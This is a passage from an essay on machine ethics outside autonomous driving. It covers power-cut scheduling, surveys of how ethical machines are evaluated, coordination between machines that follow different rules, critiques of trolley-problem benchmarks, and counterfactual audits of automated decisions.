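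Power networks have an advantage over self-driving cars because a household that loses electricity tonight can be given priority tomorrow, whereas nothing can make up for a death in a crash. *Fairly Wired* (2025) studies how to schedule which households get electricity, when and for how long. It uses the leximin principle, which makes the worst-off household as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on.

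### What machine ethics has built outside driving

Machines with ethics as their main purpose have been tested less than these systems. Tolmeijer and colleagues examined 48 of them and listed six for medicine and only two for cars. Others were for military use, engineering or home care, but nearly three-quarters had no particular domain.

Over half of the work had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. The rest used tests or formal proofs, in about equal numbers. A proof can show that a machine follows its specification, but not that the specification is right. A test needs a correct answer to compare with the machine's. Some builders of medical systems used experts' judgements for this, but experts disagree. Public opinion may reflect a shared prejudice, and the law does not cover most everyday moral questions. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no benchmarks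 for the field, and few builders released their code.

Driving offers a useful precedent for testing other automated systems. The Munich team's simulations, for example, let others examine who was harmed under each version of its planner. The survey, however, ends in 2020 and covers only work that focuses on ethics, so it leaves out much of the engineering work that affects who is harmed but doesn't mention ethics.

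Research on how machines with different rules should act together is even less developed. *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) notes that cars from different countries may follow different ethical guidelines but must agree on what to do in an emergency. *Designed to Cooperate* (2021) proposes that machines sharing roads, pavements or parking spaces should cooperate by default and consider alternatives only if that causes problems. This is a sensible starting point for delivery robots on a narrow pavement. But a machine that always cooperates is easy to exploit, just as a car that trusted false reports about brakes would be.

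More recent research explores ways to compare the rules themselves. *A Framework for Ethical Judgment of Smart City Applications* (2025) discusses a model by Cointe and colleagues in which each program explicitly represents its moral values, rules and principles so that other programs can compare them with their own. This could reveal a conflict before two machines act, but someone must still decide which rule prevails. Power networks mostly avoid this problem because one operator controls the power cuts.

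Awad and colleagues add that evaluations should include people, because people change their behaviour around machines. For instance, a judge may follow a program's advice on bail partly so that the program gets the blame if the decision becomes controversial. Tests of the program alone would not show this effect on the judge's decisions.

### The case against the precedent

Unlike many other activities, driving has traffic laws that cover most situations, licensing that sets a minimum standard of competence, and injuries that engineers can measure on a fairly standard scale. A home-care robot's designers have much less guidance. If a patient with dementia asks where her dead husband is, no law specifies whether the robot should lie, and no equivalent of crash data shows how much harm the truth would do. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that a method designed for one domain may not transfer to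 another. Drones are closer to cars because they can cause physical injuries and already have a safety regulator.

The history also does little to support treating the car debate as a precedent. Researchers published an algorithm for large kidney exchanges in 2007, seven years before Goodall's papers on crashes. Kidney exchanges and power networks developed their own ways of setting priorities, and the car debate is mainly useful as a comparison.

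Critics also argue that the field has picked up bad habits from the debate. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* says that the trolley problem seems to make experts overlook design choices that matter far more morally. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reports that simulated dilemmas are the most popular way to evaluate ethical machines. Adding dilemmas from other domains would broaden these tests but not answer the objection that dilemmas are unsuitable as tests.

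Travis LaCroix develops that objection in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*. Philosophers compare cases such as the bystander and the surgeon to find out which difference explains people's reactions. They can conclude only that if people judge the cases a certain way, a particular principle may explain why. These dilemmas are designed to have no agreed right answer, so a machine cannot pass or fail them. LaCroix fears that engineers who score machines against survey answers will mistake agreement with people for ethical behavior. Companies could then advertise a car as ethical because it does well on trolley problems. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) adds that companies have a financial incentive to do so, since customers are more likely to trust a product that seems to have moral principles.

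The objection is a convincing argument against scoring machines on hard dilemmas, but it does not rule out easier tests. A drone that chooses a crowd over an empty field is faulty under any plausible moral theory. LaCroix also accepts some uses of dilemmas, and philosophers' method of changing one detail at a time works well on software. Awad and colleagues describe experiments with résumés that are identical except for the applicant's gender, and researchers have begun to test hiring algorithms in similar ways. An auditor could submit the same kidney patient's record twice, changing only the drinking history, or simulate the same storm before and after swapping a rich district's vulnerability score with a poor one's. The auditor would learn which details affect the system's decisions without needing to know the right answer to a dilemma.
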